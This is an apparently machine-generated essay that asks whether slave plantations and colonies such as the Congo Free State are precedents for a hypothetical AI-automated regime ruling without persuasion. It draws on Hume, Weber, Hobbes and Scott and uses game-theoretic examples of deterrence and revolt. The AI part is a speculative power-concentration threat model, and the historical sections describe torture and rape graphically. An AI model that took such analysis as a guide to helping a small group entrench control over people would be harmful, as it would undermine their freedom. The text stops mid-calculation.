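# Slave and extractive colonial regimes as precedents for AI-automated rule without persuasion

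## Can rulers do without their subjects' beliefs?

Slave plantations in the Americas and several European colonies in Africa ran mainly on violence. Their rulers made little effort to convince the people under them that their rule was legitimate. Most governments put money and attention into belief management, which means anything a ruler does to shape what people think, including propaganda, censorship, religious teaching and public displays of punishment. Plantations and extractive colonies are therefore useful evidence on the old question of whether a ruler can do without the beliefs of the ruled. David Hume and Max Weber both thought that lasting rule needs some belief among the ruled. The question has come back because machines might one day do the work and the policing for which rulers have always needed people.

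Rulers may depend on two different beliefs among their subjects. Belief in legitimacy is the belief that a ruler has a right to be obeyed, and belief in the threat is the belief that disobedience will be found out and punished. A field hand who thinks his owner is a thief, but expects the patrol to catch him if he runs, believes in the threat but not in his owner's legitimacy. Terror, meaning violence intended to frighten people other than its immediate victims into obedience, can strengthen belief in the threat without changing belief in legitimacy. A regime might therefore manage without one of these beliefs while depending heavily on the other. "Persuasion" here means trying to win consent by building either belief in legitimacy or a good opinion of the ruler.

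### Spin and fear

In *Fear and Spin*, the opening chapter of their widely read book *Spin Dictators*, the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman (2022) divide modern autocrats by whether they keep power mainly through violence or persuasion. A dictator of fear represses openly and wants people to know it. Mobutu, who ruled Zaire, hanged four former ministers in front of a crowd of fifty thousand. A spin dictator tries to look competent and popular, holds elections, lets a few critical newspapers survive and hides what violence he uses. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman 2019) gives an example from Peru under Alberto Fujimori, drawn from earlier research. An aide suggested death threats against a television magnate. Fujimori's intelligence chief preferred to strip the magnate of his citizenship, which meant he could no longer keep his station under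 the rules on foreign ownership of the media.

Guriev and Treisman classify non-democratic leaders by rules of thumb. A leader is a spin dictator if at least one opposition party may run in national elections, at least a few media outlets criticise the government each year, and the state commits fewer than 10 political killings a year on average and never holds 1,000 or more political prisoners. A fear dictator has at least one year with few or no critical outlets, and either 10 or more political killings a year on average or at least 1,000 political prisoners in some year. The rest are hybrids. Among leaders who lasted five years or more, the share of fear dictators fell from 60 percent of those who took office in the 1970s to under 10 percent of those who did so in the 2000s, while the share of spin dictators rose from 13 to 53 percent.

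The shift may not last. Treisman has since written in The Conversation that spin dictators may go back to violence in a crisis, as Vladimir Putin has. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies worldwide, and Fortune (2026) reported that many of them are becoming more repressive.

Guriev and Treisman argue that autocrats use spin partly for economic reasons, because terrorising productive citizens harms a ruler more when the economy depends on innovation and on capital that can leave. They put more weight on education, because a country with many educated people has many people able to organise an opposition. Neither consideration would have mattered much to the owner of a sugar estate, who wanted cane cut and could see whether it had been.

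The plantation is a possible precedent for rule without persuasion because planters used open violence and aimed little doctrine at the people they enslaved. Twentieth-century fear dictators, by contrast, also persuaded a great deal. Hitler and Mao imposed whole ideologies and required their subjects to perform loyalty as well as obey.

Even so, fear works through belief. Suppose a worker would gain *g* by disobeying, puts the chance of getting caught at *p*, and expects a punishment that would cost him *s*. The threat deters him when

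*p* × *s* > *g*.

If a worker thinks the chance of capture is one in ten, the punishment has to be more than ten times as bad as the disobedience is good. If he thinks it is nine in ten, a punishment slightly worse than the gain is enough. Guriev and Treisman observe that dictators with weak states therefore rely on horrible punishments to make up for poor detection. Deterrence depends on the worker's own estimates of the chance of capture and the severity of the punishment, so a ruler has to manage those estimates, for example through public executions. A ruler can instead stop people from acting at all, as with a locked gate, which holds a man whatever he believes. Guriev and Treisman note that better monitoring lets rulers detain troublemakers in advance, and a ruler who could do that reliably would depend less on anyone's belief in the threat.

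### AI-automated rule

AI-automated rule is a hypothetical regime in which machines controlled by a small group do most of the production and most of the enforcement. Rulers have needed people for both. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes states' dependence on citizens for labour and taxes from their dependence on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

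Production and policing could be automated separately. A ruler with automated mines and farms but human police could ignore the opinions of miners and farmers, but would still have to keep the police loyal. If the police were machines and the farmers human, the ruler would not have to fear a mutiny but would still need the farmers to bring in a harvest. Only a ruler who had automated both could plausibly be indifferent to what nearly everyone thinks.

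### The argument

The case for treating plantations and extractive colonies as precedents comes down to four lines.

1. Rulers manage beliefs because they need cooperation.
2. Slave plantations and the Congo Free State needed little willing cooperation and persuaded little.
3. Automation would remove the need for cooperation.
4. So automated rulers would persuade little.

The argument is not valid as it stands. If rulers persuade whenever they need cooperation, it doesn't follow that they stop when they don't need it, since they might have another reason to persuade, such as fear of revolt. The "because" in line 1 therefore has to mean "only because", or at least "mainly because". On Guriev and Treisman's account, a spin dictator survives by removing the desire to rebel, and a ruler who wanted no work from anyone could still worry about rebellion. For line 1 to support the conclusion, either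 staying quiet must count as cooperation, which makes line 3 harder to establish, or fear of revolt must be a minor motive for persuasion.

Line 2 contains two factual claims, that these regimes needed little willing cooperation and that they persuaded little. It also depends on the first having caused the second. Planters may have neglected persuasion because they did not need it, because they lacked the means, or because they did not plan to stay.

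The answer also depends on whose cooperation one counts. In *The Social Implications of Sugar* (2017), the historian Trevor Burnard and the economists Laura Panza and Jeffrey Williamson reconstruct incomes in Jamaica around 1774. They find that rich whites accepted high taxes, which paid for security and for generous relief to poor whites, and that this relief headed off political discontent over the cost of living. They roughly estimate that a poor white person may have received £7 to £8 a year. An owner spent about £6 or £6.50 a year on an enslaved person. The planters therefore bought the goodwill of the free minority, so Line 2 can hold for the enslaved without holding for the island as a whole.

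Automation would remove the need for cooperation only if both halves of the definition were met to a high degree. People have to repair the machines, supply them and give them orders. If they are numerous or hard to replace, the ruler needs their cooperation and has a reason to care what they believe. The members of the small group at the top also need one another's cooperation.

Line 4 then depends on the cost of persuasion as well as the need for it, because a ruler has reason to persuade when the benefit exceeds the cost. Automation might reduce the benefit, but it would probably reduce the cost too. Guriev and Treisman argue that new information technology makes both fear and spin more efficient, and that it may help spin more. The conclusion holds only if the benefit of persuasion falls faster than its cost. A ruler who could have flattering news written and delivered for almost nothing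 might do it even if it was unlikely to help.

Guriev and Treisman doubt that perfect surveillance would make cruelty unnecessary, even though a high *p* allows a low *s* in the inequality above. They cite research in which today's remaining fear dictators combine digital tools with harsher methods, and they point out that a ruler may use more repression when it gets cheaper. Since what a new technology makes possible is a poor guide to what rulers will do with it, it is useful to look at rulers who were in something like this position.

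### The main cases

England took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, and slavery lasted there until the 1830s. The island mainly produced sugar for export. Around 1774, according to Burnard and colleagues, enslaved people made up over 90 percent of the population, and the richest tenth of the island's people received 65 percent of all income. That made Jamaica more unequal than any other pre-industrial economy for which comparable estimates exist. Deaths among enslaved people exceeded births, and planters made up the difference by buying captives from Africa every year.

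**Saint-Domingue** was the French colony on the western side of Hispaniola, where a slave revolt in August 1791 began the revolution that created Haiti in 1804. It was the world's largest sugar producer and grew half the world's coffee, according to Mapping Haitian Revolution's *The Rise of the Plantation System*. The colonial census of 1789 counted 434,429 enslaved people, 30,831 whites and 24,848 free people of colour, or nearly eight enslaved people for every free one. Mapping Haitian Revolution puts the ratio at ten to one by 1791. Here too, owners relied on importing enslaved people. According to a textbook account, Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue*, they did so because they expected to earn more by working people ruthlessly and buying new ones than by feeding and resting them well enough to raise children.

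**The US South.** Slavery in the southern states lasted until 1865, and by the nineteenth century its main export crop was cotton. The 1860 census counted nearly four million enslaved people, about a third of the slaveholding states' population. Whites were a majority in most of the region. Congress had banned the import of captives from 1808, and the enslaved population grew through births.

**The Congo Free State.** King Leopold II of Belgium ruled a large part of central Africa as his personal possession from 1885 until the Belgian state took it over in 1908. His officials and the companies to which he granted territory extracted ivory and later, above all, wild rubber. Nobody took a census, and estimates of the population in 1885 range from under ten million to twenty million or more. Only about 3,000 Europeans lived there at the end of Leopold's rule, and most of the soldiers who enforced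 the demand for rubber were African. The Free State generally did not own the people who gathered the rubber, so their work falls under coerced labour, meaning work obtained by force or the threat of force, whether or not the worker is legally owned.

### What makes a historical analogy sound

The strength of an analogy between two regimes depends on the causal claim behind it, and other similarities add little. To support that claim, one has to identify what produced the outcome in the old regime, show that the same cause is present in the new one, and check that nothing in the new one would prevent the effect.

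Two slave societies can treat enslaved people very differently, so one can be a poor guide to the other. In 1774 Jamaica and the American South were both under the British crown, and both had plantations, overseers and laws that treated people as property. Burnard and colleagues estimate that enslaved people in Jamaica received 29 to 32 percent of the value of their work in food, clothing and other upkeep, compared with 52 to 61 percent in the American South. Jamaica imported much of its food at high prices and used its best land for sugar, and the slave trade kept supplying replacements.

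Slave owners' neglect of persuasion has several possible causes. Owners may not have needed goodwill, because field work was simple to supervise and force was enough to get it done. Persuasion may have been hard, since by 1791 most of the enslaved in Saint-Domingue were probably African-born, and many would have shared no language with their owners. Or owners may not have cared about the colony's future. Burnard and colleagues think that white Jamaicans in general took little interest in the island's long-term prospects. Only the first explanation supports the argument, because an AI-automated ruler would have no trouble with languages and might expect to rule for a very long time.

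Differences among the four cases help separate these explanations. By 1860 nearly all the enslaved people in the US South were American-born and spoke English, and their owners lived among them and meant to stay. If those owners tried to persuade much more than Jamaican planters did, while relying just as heavily on force, then language and settlement probably explain more of the lack of persuasion in the Caribbean than the absence of any need for goodwill does. But the comparison is small, and three of the four cases belonged to a single Atlantic slave system, so they are not independent.

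Unlike the hypothetical ruler, the rulers of all four regimes also wanted their subjects' labour and relied on human soldiers, sentries, patrols and overseers to carry out their threats. Their need for labour affected their use of violence as well as persuasion. Planters whipped people largely to make them work, but they also had some reason to keep them alive, though a weak one where replacements were cheap. A ruler whose machines did the work would have neither motive.

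## Legitimacy, self-interest and fear as grounds for obedience

Four beliefs can keep people obedient. A person may believe that the regime is legitimate, that it will carry out its threats, that obeying brings him something he would otherwise lack, such as a salary, land or protection from bandits, or that other subjects will not rise and he would be rebelling alone. He can hold some of these beliefs without the others and still obey. A tax collector who despises the king may work hard for his salary. A villager who thinks the king is a usurper, gets nothing from him and knows that the local garrison is small may still stay at home on the day of a revolt because he expects his neighbours to do the same.

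Self-interest and fear can be hard to tell apart as grounds for obedience, because escaping a whipping is also a benefit of a sort. One way to separate them is to ask what a person would lose if the regime disappeared. A tax collector would lose his salary, but a worker who cuts cane only to avoid being whipped would lose nothing, so he obeys because he believes the threat.

### Hume on opinion

The best-known argument that every ruler depends on belief comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. He reasoned that because force is always on the side of the governed, the governors have only opinion to support them. He applied this to military despotisms as well as free governments.

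Hume distinguished opinion of interest from opinion of right. Opinion of interest is the sense that people in general benefit from government, together with the belief that the present government is as good as any other that could easily replace it. Opinion of right is the belief that someone is entitled to power or property. People tend to believe that any government that is old enough has a right to power. Opinion of right to power is close to belief in legitimacy. Opinion of interest resembles the belief that obeying is in one's own interest, except that it concerns the benefit to people in general.

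Hume treated fear, affection and the hope of private reward as secondary motives, which could strengthen a ruler's authority but not create it. People look to a man for favours only if he already holds power or seems likely to get it. Likewise, a tyrant's own strength does not reach far, and people fear him because others will obey him. Hume wrote that all the tyrant's power beyond this strength rests "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others".

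By writing "presumed", Hume concedes that a tyrant can keep power without anyone accepting his title. If ten guards all hate a tyrant, but each expects the other nine to kill him for refusing an order, all ten obey and the tyrant is safe, even though nobody thinks he has a right to rule or that his rule does any good. Hume's argument shows only that a tyrant's power depends on what people expect of one another.

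Hume described a ruler much like this in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). A bold man at the head of an army or faction can often subdue a people a hundred times more numerous than his supporters. He prevents open communication, so that his enemies cannot find out how many they are, and he gives them no time to assemble. Even the men who helped him seize power may wish for his fall, but none of them knows what the others want, and Hume called this ignorance the "sole cause" of the usurper's security. On this account, people obey almost entirely because they believe that others will not rise.

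In the earlier essay, Hume had already limited his claim about ordinary subjects. An Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor could drive his "harmless subjects, like brute beasts", against their will, but he had to lead his Mamluks (slaves bought and trained as soldiers) or his praetorian guard by their opinion. A despot therefore has to win over his soldiers but can ignore what everyone else thinks of him. Calling these subjects harmless seems at odds with Hume's earlier statement that force is always on the side of the governed. The two statements are consistent if large numbers give people force only when they can act together.

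In a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Hume and Liberty, Simple and Complicated*, Hume also observed that a sultan is master of any individual's life and fortune but cannot impose new taxes. Hume's explanation was that a power founded on opinion cannot overturn other opinions that are just as deeply rooted. Another, simpler explanation is that confiscation harms one man, who can do little about it, while a new tax gives everybody the same grievance at once.

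The blog post *Medo como base de governar* (2012) reproduces part of an essay whose author holds that fear is deeper and more primitive than public opinion, which rests on it. This may well be right as history, and Hume himself thought that almost all governments had begun in conquest or usurpation. But Hume's main point still holds, because subjects fear a ruler only if they expect his men to obey him.

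Hume also thought that rule by fear alone was a stage governments pass through. In his account, people obey a new government mostly from fear and necessity, and the prince has to watch for every sign of insurrection. Over time, his subjects get used to his family and come to regard its rule as lawful. Caribbean slavery only partly fits this pattern, because planters kept buying captives and so always ruled many people who had recently been brought there by force. The US South is a better test of whether time alone produces acceptance, because most enslaved people there were American-born.

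### Weber on dropping the claim to legitimacy

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, paid more attention than Hume did to the ruler's staff. He defined authority as the probability that a given group of people will obey a ruler's commands. Ruling many people normally requires a staff who will reliably carry out those commands. Weber thought a staff who served only for material advantage would be relatively unstable, and that even custom and affection were not enough to make them reliable. Normally they also believed in the ruler's legitimacy, because he held office under the law, because tradition made his position sacred, or because they were devoted to him as an extraordinary person. Weber also concluded from experience that every system of authority tries to cultivate such a belief.

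A little later Weber described an exception. A regime may be so sure of its dominance that it "can afford to drop even the pretence of a claim to legitimacy". This requires that the chief and his staff have an obvious common interest against the subjects, as bodyguards and praetorians often do, and that the subjects be helpless. Weber said that this often happens in practice. Even then, he thought, the chief's authority over his staff has some basis, and the kind of basis greatly affects how the regime works.

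This passage is very close to Hume's example of the sultan, and is the strongest support in classical social theory for the idea of rule without persuasion. But Weber also wrote that every true relation of authority involves "a certain minimum of voluntary submission". If helpless people cannot submit voluntarily, the two passages conflict.

Whether the passages agree depends on what counts as voluntary. Weber explained voluntary compliance as an interest in obeying, which may come from genuine acceptance or from an ulterior motive. Someone who obeys to avoid a flogging has such an interest. If that is enough to make obedience voluntary, the passages agree, because helpless subjects prefer obedience to the alternative, and a ruler can make them obey without claiming any right to rule.

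On the looser reading of Weber, which seems better, a choice made under threat of flogging can still be voluntary. On the stricter reading it is not, so the ruler has authority over his staff but only power over everyone else. Weber did call the slave the limiting case, in which formal subjection to authority is "absolutely involuntary", but he was describing how people come under someone's authority, and contrasting the slave with the official, who takes up his post by contract and can resign. A slave never agreed to be owned, but he still decides whether to work or risk the whip. Both readings allow a ruler to govern helpless people without persuading them, and they differ only over whether to call the result authority.

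The exception is harder to reconcile with Weber's generalisation that every system of authority tries to cultivate belief in its legitimacy. He may have meant that a regime which no longer cultivates this belief among its subjects still does so among its staff. Or he may have meant that rulers usually claim legitimacy even when they don't need to. The second reading would weaken the argument that automated rulers would persuade little, because they might continue to persuade people even when they could rule without it.

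### Hobbes on the captive in chains

Thomas Hobbes discussed the plainest case of a helpless subject, a man in chains, in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that a victor in war gains the right to rule the defeated through a covenant, not through victory itself. In this covenant, the defeated man promises, in words or by some other clear sign, to serve the victor in return for his life and the liberty of his body. A captive kept in prison or in bonds has made no such promise, so he owes no obedience and may justly break out, kill his master or carry him off. Hobbes says that slaves who work in fetters do so to avoid their taskmasters' cruelty, not out of duty.

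Hobbes thought that a promise to obey is binding even when it is made out of fear. He argued that people set up every kind of sovereign out of fear, so if fear cancelled promises, nobody would owe obedience to anyone. The servant differs from the captive because his master has taken off the chains and trusts him.

Hobbes was writing about who owes obedience to whom, but his distinction also matters in practice. Chains restrain a man whatever he believes, but they can't make him cut cane. To get him to work, the taskmaster has to make him expect something worse if he refuses. A master who wants labour therefore needs the people he enslaves to believe his threats, even if he doesn't need them to believe anything else.

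Most plantation slaves fell somewhere between captives in bonds and trusted servants. They had the use of their limbs because field work required it, but they had promised nothing, and their owners held them with whips and patrols. Hobbes might have answered that they had signalled consent by accepting the liberty of their bodies. Hume rejected this type of argument in *Of the Original Contract*, with a comparison that closely fits the slave trade. A man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

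### Compliance without consent

Historians of colonialism have argued about how far European empires won their subjects' consent. In *Dominance without Hegemony* (1997), the Indian historian Ranajit Guha held that the British state ruled mainly by persuasion at home, while the state it created in South Asia ruled mainly by coercion. "Hegemony" is a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for rule that the lower classes largely accept. In *Struggles for Hegemony have not Ceased* (2022), the political theorist Partha Chatterjee explains how Guha built on it. In Guha's account, the dominant side in every society with unequal power uses a mixture of coercion and persuasion, and the subordinate side responds with a mixture of collaboration and resistance. Guha calls this hegemony only where persuasion outweighs coercion.

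Dominance without hegemony can include a lot of persuasion, and by Chatterjee's account, Guha found plenty of it in British India. British talk of improvement combined with an Indian religious idea that the rich hold their wealth in trust for society. Many subjects understood their obedience partly through *bhakti*, or devotion. Even the coercion had a moral side, since the British idea of order drew on *danda*, a traditional claim to the authority to punish. British India is therefore at most a precedent for a regime that relied less on persuasion than on coercion.

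The historian Frederick Cooper (2023), in *Understanding Power Relations in a Colonial Context*, objects to both halves of Guha's phrase "dominance without hegemony". He argues that outside areas of dense settlement or very valuable trade, European forces were usually too thinly spread to dominate anyone steadily and relied mostly on occasional terror. Colonial regimes also kept trying for hegemony. They tried to convince the colonised that their position was natural, and they depended on chiefs who had some legitimacy of their own.

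The point about hegemony weakens Guha's argument less than it seems to, because he was describing the balance between coercion and persuasion, and a regime can try to persuade people and fail. The point about force matters more for the theory of terror, because soldiers who pass through a district only occasionally need punishments that villagers will remember until the next visit.

In *Subaltern Studies Revisited*, the sociologist Vivek Chibber (2014) criticizes Guha's comparison with Europe, arguing that the capitalists of England and France were no more committed than Indian capitalists to a political culture that included the lower classes. Chatterjee had answered an earlier version of this criticism by saying that Guha made no claims about the great European revolutions. Chibber responds by quoting a passage in which Guha refers to the bourgeoisie's triumphs of 1648 and 1789. Chibber's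 argument seems stronger than Chatterjee's. If he is right about Europe, rule with little consent is less peculiar to colonies than Guha thought, but Guha's description of India could still be correct.

A historian weighing persuasion against coercion has to know why people obeyed, and their behaviour is poor evidence of that. The American political scientist James Scott did two years of fieldwork, from 1978 to 1980, in a Malaysian rice-farming village of 70 households. In *Weapons of the weak*, he used it to argue that Marxists were wrong to explain the quiet of the poor by saying that they had absorbed the ideas of the rich. In a later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance*, he distinguished the "public transcript", the agreement that subordinates show in front of the powerful, from the "hidden transcript" of what they say when it is safe. Diggit Magazine's *Hidden transcripts* explains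 that what looks like hegemony may be a performance. Weber had similarly written that whole groups may fake loyalty because it suits them.

Outward compliance can also be incomplete. In a 1989 essay on everyday resistance, Scott listed foot-dragging, feigned ignorance, false compliance, pilfering, desertion and arson among the weapons of people with little power. One person can do most of these things alone, and a master may never find out. A slave who worked slowly while looking busy would seem obedient to an overseer.

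If Scott is right that compliance doesn't show that people believe in a ruler's right to rule, it doesn't show that they reject it either. A historian needs other evidence, such as songs, private talk, or what people did when the guards left. People who hide their opinions from informers will often hide them from one another too, so each is likely to underestimate how many others would join a revolt.

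### A worked example of deterrence and revolt

Scott thought that open rebellion was extremely rare in farming societies. It can be rare even where nobody accepts the ruler's right to rule.

Suppose a ruler has 200 subjects, none of whom thinks that he has any right to their obedience. Disobedience would gain each of them 10. Punishment would cost 100, and the ruler has the means to punish 10 people. He is certain to punish a lone rebel, who would therefore lose 100 in order to gain 10. If *N* people rise and *N* is greater than 10, each faces a chance of punishment of 10/*N*. Rising then pays when

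100 × 10/*N* < 10, which means *N* > 100.

It pays only for someone who expects more than 100 people to join, counting himself.

| Number who rise | Chance of punishment for each | Expected cost | Net gain from rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | −90 |
| 50 | 20% | 20 | −10 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 200 | 5% | 5 | +5 |

Each of the 200 could expect a net gain of 5 if they all revolted, but does better to stay quiet if nobody else revolts. Both outcomes are stable because no one gains by changing course alone, so the same 200 people, with the same hatred of the ruler, might revolt together or never revolt.

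A subject's doubt about whether others will rise favours the ruler. Suppose he thinks that either everyone else will rise or nobody will, and that the chance of everyone rising is *q*. His expected loss from rising is 100 × (1 − *q*) + 5 × *q*, which is below 10 only if *q* is above 18/19, or about 95 percent. The ruler can therefore deter him by leaving him with more than a one in nineteen chance of rising alone, even if he doesn't think a revolt is hopeless. Preventing meetings, as Hume's usurper did, can create that much doubt.

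The ruler can do better still by announcing whom he will punish first. Suppose he numbers his subjects from 1 to 200 and promises to punish the ten rebels with the lowest numbers. The first ten stay at home because they would certainly be punished. Numbers 11 to 20 can foresee this and know that they would then have the lowest numbers in any revolt, so they stay at home too, and the same reasoning carries on up to number 200. The threat of ten punishments is then enough to hold down 200 people, provided that everyone believes the ruler will stick to his list and trusts the others to reason in the same way. Real people may not follow twenty steps of reasoning, but a ruler who goes after ringleaders still gets some of the benefit, because a revolt needs somebody to go first.

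With more force, the ruler would not need his subjects to doubt one another. If he could punish 20 people, each of the 200 would face a one in ten chance of punishment even if everyone revolted. The expected loss would be 10, equal to the gain. If he could punish more than 20, the expected loss would exceed the gain however many people joined. But his subjects would have to know this. A subject who wrongly thought the ruler could punish only 5 people would revolt as soon as he expected more than 50 to join. The ruler would then have to put down a revolt he could have prevented by showing his strength.

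This ruler can manage without belief in his legitimacy, but it would still help him. Suppose his subjects came to think disobedience was wrong, and guilt reduced its value to them from 10 to 2. A revolt of all 200 would no longer be worthwhile, because each would still expect to lose 5 through punishment. The ruler would need the means to punish only 4 people, rather than 20, to be safe whatever his subjects expected of one another. Force and persuasion are substitutes here, and a ruler's choice between them depends partly on which takes fewer resources.

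The example assumes that the men who punish will obey the ruler, but Hume and Weber both thought these were the people he had to win over. It also sets the gain from revolt at 10, although overthrowing a regime would be worth far more than a day's disobedience. Finally, it treats punishment as equally bad for everyone, although people whose lives are already close to unbearable may have little left to fear.

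Even with these complications, a ruler does not need his subjects to think he has a right to rule. But the complications make his position depend even more on what subjects expect him to be able to do. A ruler who relies on terror still needs subjects to believe his threats, because punishment deters only people who expect it.

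## Terror on slave plantations

Around 1750, about 130,000 Black people and 10,000 white people lived in Jamaica. Bryan Edwards, a planter and historian of the British West Indies, thought that government in any slave country rested mainly on fear, which "supersedes all questions of right". Few Jamaican planters tried to persuade the people they enslaved that slavery was just. Planters did try to shape other beliefs, including beliefs about a runaway's chances of getting away, whether a revolt could succeed, and even what happened to people after death. Slaveholders in the US South used the whip too, but many also supported preaching on the duty to obey.

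### Thomas Thistlewood's punishments

Much of what historians know about daily violence in Jamaica comes from the diary of Thomas Thistlewood, an Englishman who landed there in 1750, aged 29 and almost penniless. Within weeks he watched his host have a dead runaway dug up and beheaded so that the head could go on a pole. Burnard's *Violence in Jamaica* describes how Thistlewood got used to such violence. As overseer of a sugar estate named Egypt, he came to give 70 to 100 lashes at a time, often for minor offences. He rubbed lime juice into the wounds, made men work in chains and raped most of the women under his control. In a punishment called "Derby's dose", according to a reviewer in The New York Review of Books, he forced one enslaved person to defecate into another's mouth, which he then wired shut for four or five hours. Burnard's earlier book about the diary, *Mastery, Tyranny and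 Desire*, describes white rule as resting on terror against the minds of enslaved people as well as their bodies.

These punishments did not stop people from running away. In 1756, 28 people ran away from Egypt, and Thistlewood lost 665 days of work. He sent trusted enslaved men to look for them, which took another 95 days of work, and the searchers did not hurry. He mentioned only one runaway whom another overseer sent back that year. The colony's laws let owners and overseers punish almost as they liked, but the colony gave them hardly any practical help. Burnard argues that they used extreme violence partly because they had few other means of control.

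In terms of the inequality *p* × *s* > *g*, Thistlewood had a low chance of catching people and made up for it with severe punishment. After a large revolt in 1760, the colony organised patrols and white neighbours began to return one another's runaways, which raised the chance of capture. Thistlewood gave up Derby's dose and his other most sadistic punishments, though he still whipped people often, and in 1771 only three people ran away from him. The inequality would predict this, but he had also become more experienced and had left the sugar estate for a livestock and vegetable farm, which people had less reason to flee.

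Enslaved people also had to judge how well armed a white man was. *Theater of terror* (Burnard, 1999) describes a white man named John who faced a group of slaves, one of whom had a knife. John threatened to take out his pistols and shoot anyone who moved. It was a bluff, but the man with the knife ran into the bush, and John whipped six people.

Fear of white men did not make enslaved people loyal to them. When a runaway named Congo Sam attacked Thistlewood in December 1752, the enslaved men nearby watched without helping either man. One of them, London, later refused to support Thistlewood at Sam's trial. The sociologist Orlando Patterson, whom Burnard largely follows, argues that Jamaican slaveholders never won the consent on which Hobbes based the duty to obey.

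Planters did write defences of slavery, but James Knight and Edward Long were not writing for field workers. Knight argued in a manuscript of the 1730s and 1740s that Africans should be thankful to have escaped the arbitrary power of their kings. In his *History of Jamaica* (1774), published in London, Long assured readers that owners had a financial interest in treating enslaved people well.

In 1771 the French Crown argued that masters in Saint-Domingue who abused their power should be reprimanded in secret, so that slaves would go on believing that "the master can do no wrong". This looks like an attempt to make slaves see their masters' rule as legitimate, but the Crown may have cared more about making masters seem powerful than making them seem just. Its stated aim was to keep a much larger population in submission, and secrecy would also keep enslaved people from learning that anybody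 could overrule their owner.

### Punishing the dead

A threat of death does not frighten someone who would rather die. The historian Vincent Brown (2003), in *Spiritual Terror and Sacred Authority in Jamaican Slave Society*, collects testimony that many African captives killed themselves, and that they often expected death to take them home to their kin. A former overseer said new arrivals constantly told him they preferred dying to living. A millwright remembered fourteen people who rose one Sunday, fled to the woods and cut their throats together. Economists call what a worker can expect after escaping or refusing the work an "outside option". For people who believed they would return to Africa when they died, death was an outside option they preferred to slavery.

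Owners therefore mutilated the bodies of slaves who killed themselves. Richard Ligon, who wrote about Barbados in the seventeenth century, described how a Colonel Walrond lost three or four of his most valuable slaves to suicide. Walrond had the head of one of them fixed on a pole twelve feet high, marched the others around it and made them confirm whose head it was. He then asked how the body could have gone home without it. In eighteenth-century Jamaica, owners hung up or burned the bodies of suicides. A clergyman there wrote in 1751 that Africans seemed to find the loss of their funeral rites a greater punishment than death.

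Ligon reported that Walrond's audience believed him and that the suicides stopped. Brown doubts that the method worked in general, because suicide remained common in the Caribbean and he found little or no direct evidence that Africans thought a missing head would prevent their return. In parts of West Africa, people beheaded slaves when a noble died so that the slaves could serve him in the next world. Walrond's reasoning may have impressed English Protestants more than it impressed the enslaved Africans he was trying to deter.

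Brown thinks slaveholders used this "spiritual terror" to assert a right to rule. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that Walrond was trying to prove death was no escape from him. Someone could believe that death was no escape and still think Walrond had no right to keep anyone enslaved.

Owners also put up heads to deter rebellion and flight. When the novelist Matthew Lewis asked about a skull on a pole near Montego Bay, he heard about the plot against an owner that had led to the execution. The skull had been there for about five years. In 1731 landowners in a remote district asked for their own court because they thought a trial and punishment nearby would frighten people more than news of one forty miles away.

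English judges also used public executions, but their audiences shared their religion and understood the ceremony, and the judges often showed mercy. Jamaican slave courts met irregularly and allowed no appeal. One planter remarked that a court might condemn a man in one hour and have him executed in the next. Brown attributes the difference partly to turnover. New captives and overseers kept arriving and dying, so planters could not assume that people had learned the rules, let alone accepted them.

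Some owners used beliefs that enslaved people already held. In 1740 Charles Leslie described an oath that masters ordered Africans to take when something had gone missing. An elder opened a grave and put a little of the earth in each person's mouth. Those taking the oath believed that a guilty person's belly would swell and kill him. A thief who shared this belief would feel certain of being found out, however careless the overseer was.

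### The revolt of 1760

Tacky's Revolt of 1760–61 was the most extensive slave revolt in the eighteenth-century British Caribbean. More than 1,000 people took part, according to Brown. They killed 60 whites, and 300 to 400 Black people died during the fighting and reprisals, some by suicide.

The rebels had some reason to think the whites would bargain. The Maroons, communities of people who had escaped slavery and lived in the interior, had fought the British until 1739, when the British made peace and left them free. On 1 August 1760 Thistlewood wrote down another white man's statement that the rebels meant to burn plantations until the whites freed them too. The report is second-hand and comes from an enemy, but the aim is plausible. The rebels did not have to defeat the British Empire if they could make the British prefer a settlement to a war. One leader, Wager, had served on his owner's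 naval ship and had probably joined the British invasion of Guadeloupe, so he knew something about British strength. The rebels seem to have misjudged the Maroons, who fought on the government's side and killed Tacky.

Obeah, a set of healing and spiritual practices with African origins, weakened two beliefs that planters depended on. Obeah men gave the rebels charms against bullets, which would make punishment seem less likely. They also administered loyalty oaths with a drink of blood, rum and grave dirt. In the earlier example of 200 subjects, rebelling made sense only for someone who expected more than 100 people to join. An oath that people feared to break could make them confident that enough others would.

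The authorities took obeah seriously enough to compete with it. One obeah man declared at his execution that white people had no power to kill him, and the Black spectators were astonished when he died. Officials tried electrical machines and magic lanterns on other obeah men. Most were unimpressed, but after several severe shocks one man admitted that his master's obeah was stronger than his own. Jamaica's Assembly outlawed obeah in 1760. No law had explicitly restricted it for most of the century until then, according to *Emergence of Caribbean Spiritual Politics*, a chapter of *The Cultural Politics of Obeah*. Brown counts 85 obeah cases in the slave courts between 1814 and 1818, 51 of which ended in conviction.

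The colony also displayed its strength. When a smaller rising broke out in one parish in 1765, the militia marched through every part of Westmoreland, Thistlewood's parish, with drums beating. Nobody there revolted. Burnard partly credits informers and better preparation, so the march may not have made much difference. He agrees with the historian David Geggus, who studied the 1790s, that visible solidarity among whites affected whether enslaved people would risk a revolt.

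### How often Bennet Barrow whipped

Historians of the US South have argued for half a century over the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana planter who recorded 160 whippings in 23 months in 1840 and 1841. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman used it to support their view that planters relied less on the whip, and more on rewards, than people had thought. They calculated the average number of whippings per field worker. San José State University's account of the dispute explains that they used an inventory from 1854, the year Barrow died, when he owned 200 people and about 120 of them worked. Since 23 months is 1.92 years, the calculation is

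160 ÷ 120 ÷ 1.92 ≈ 0.7 whippings per worker per year.

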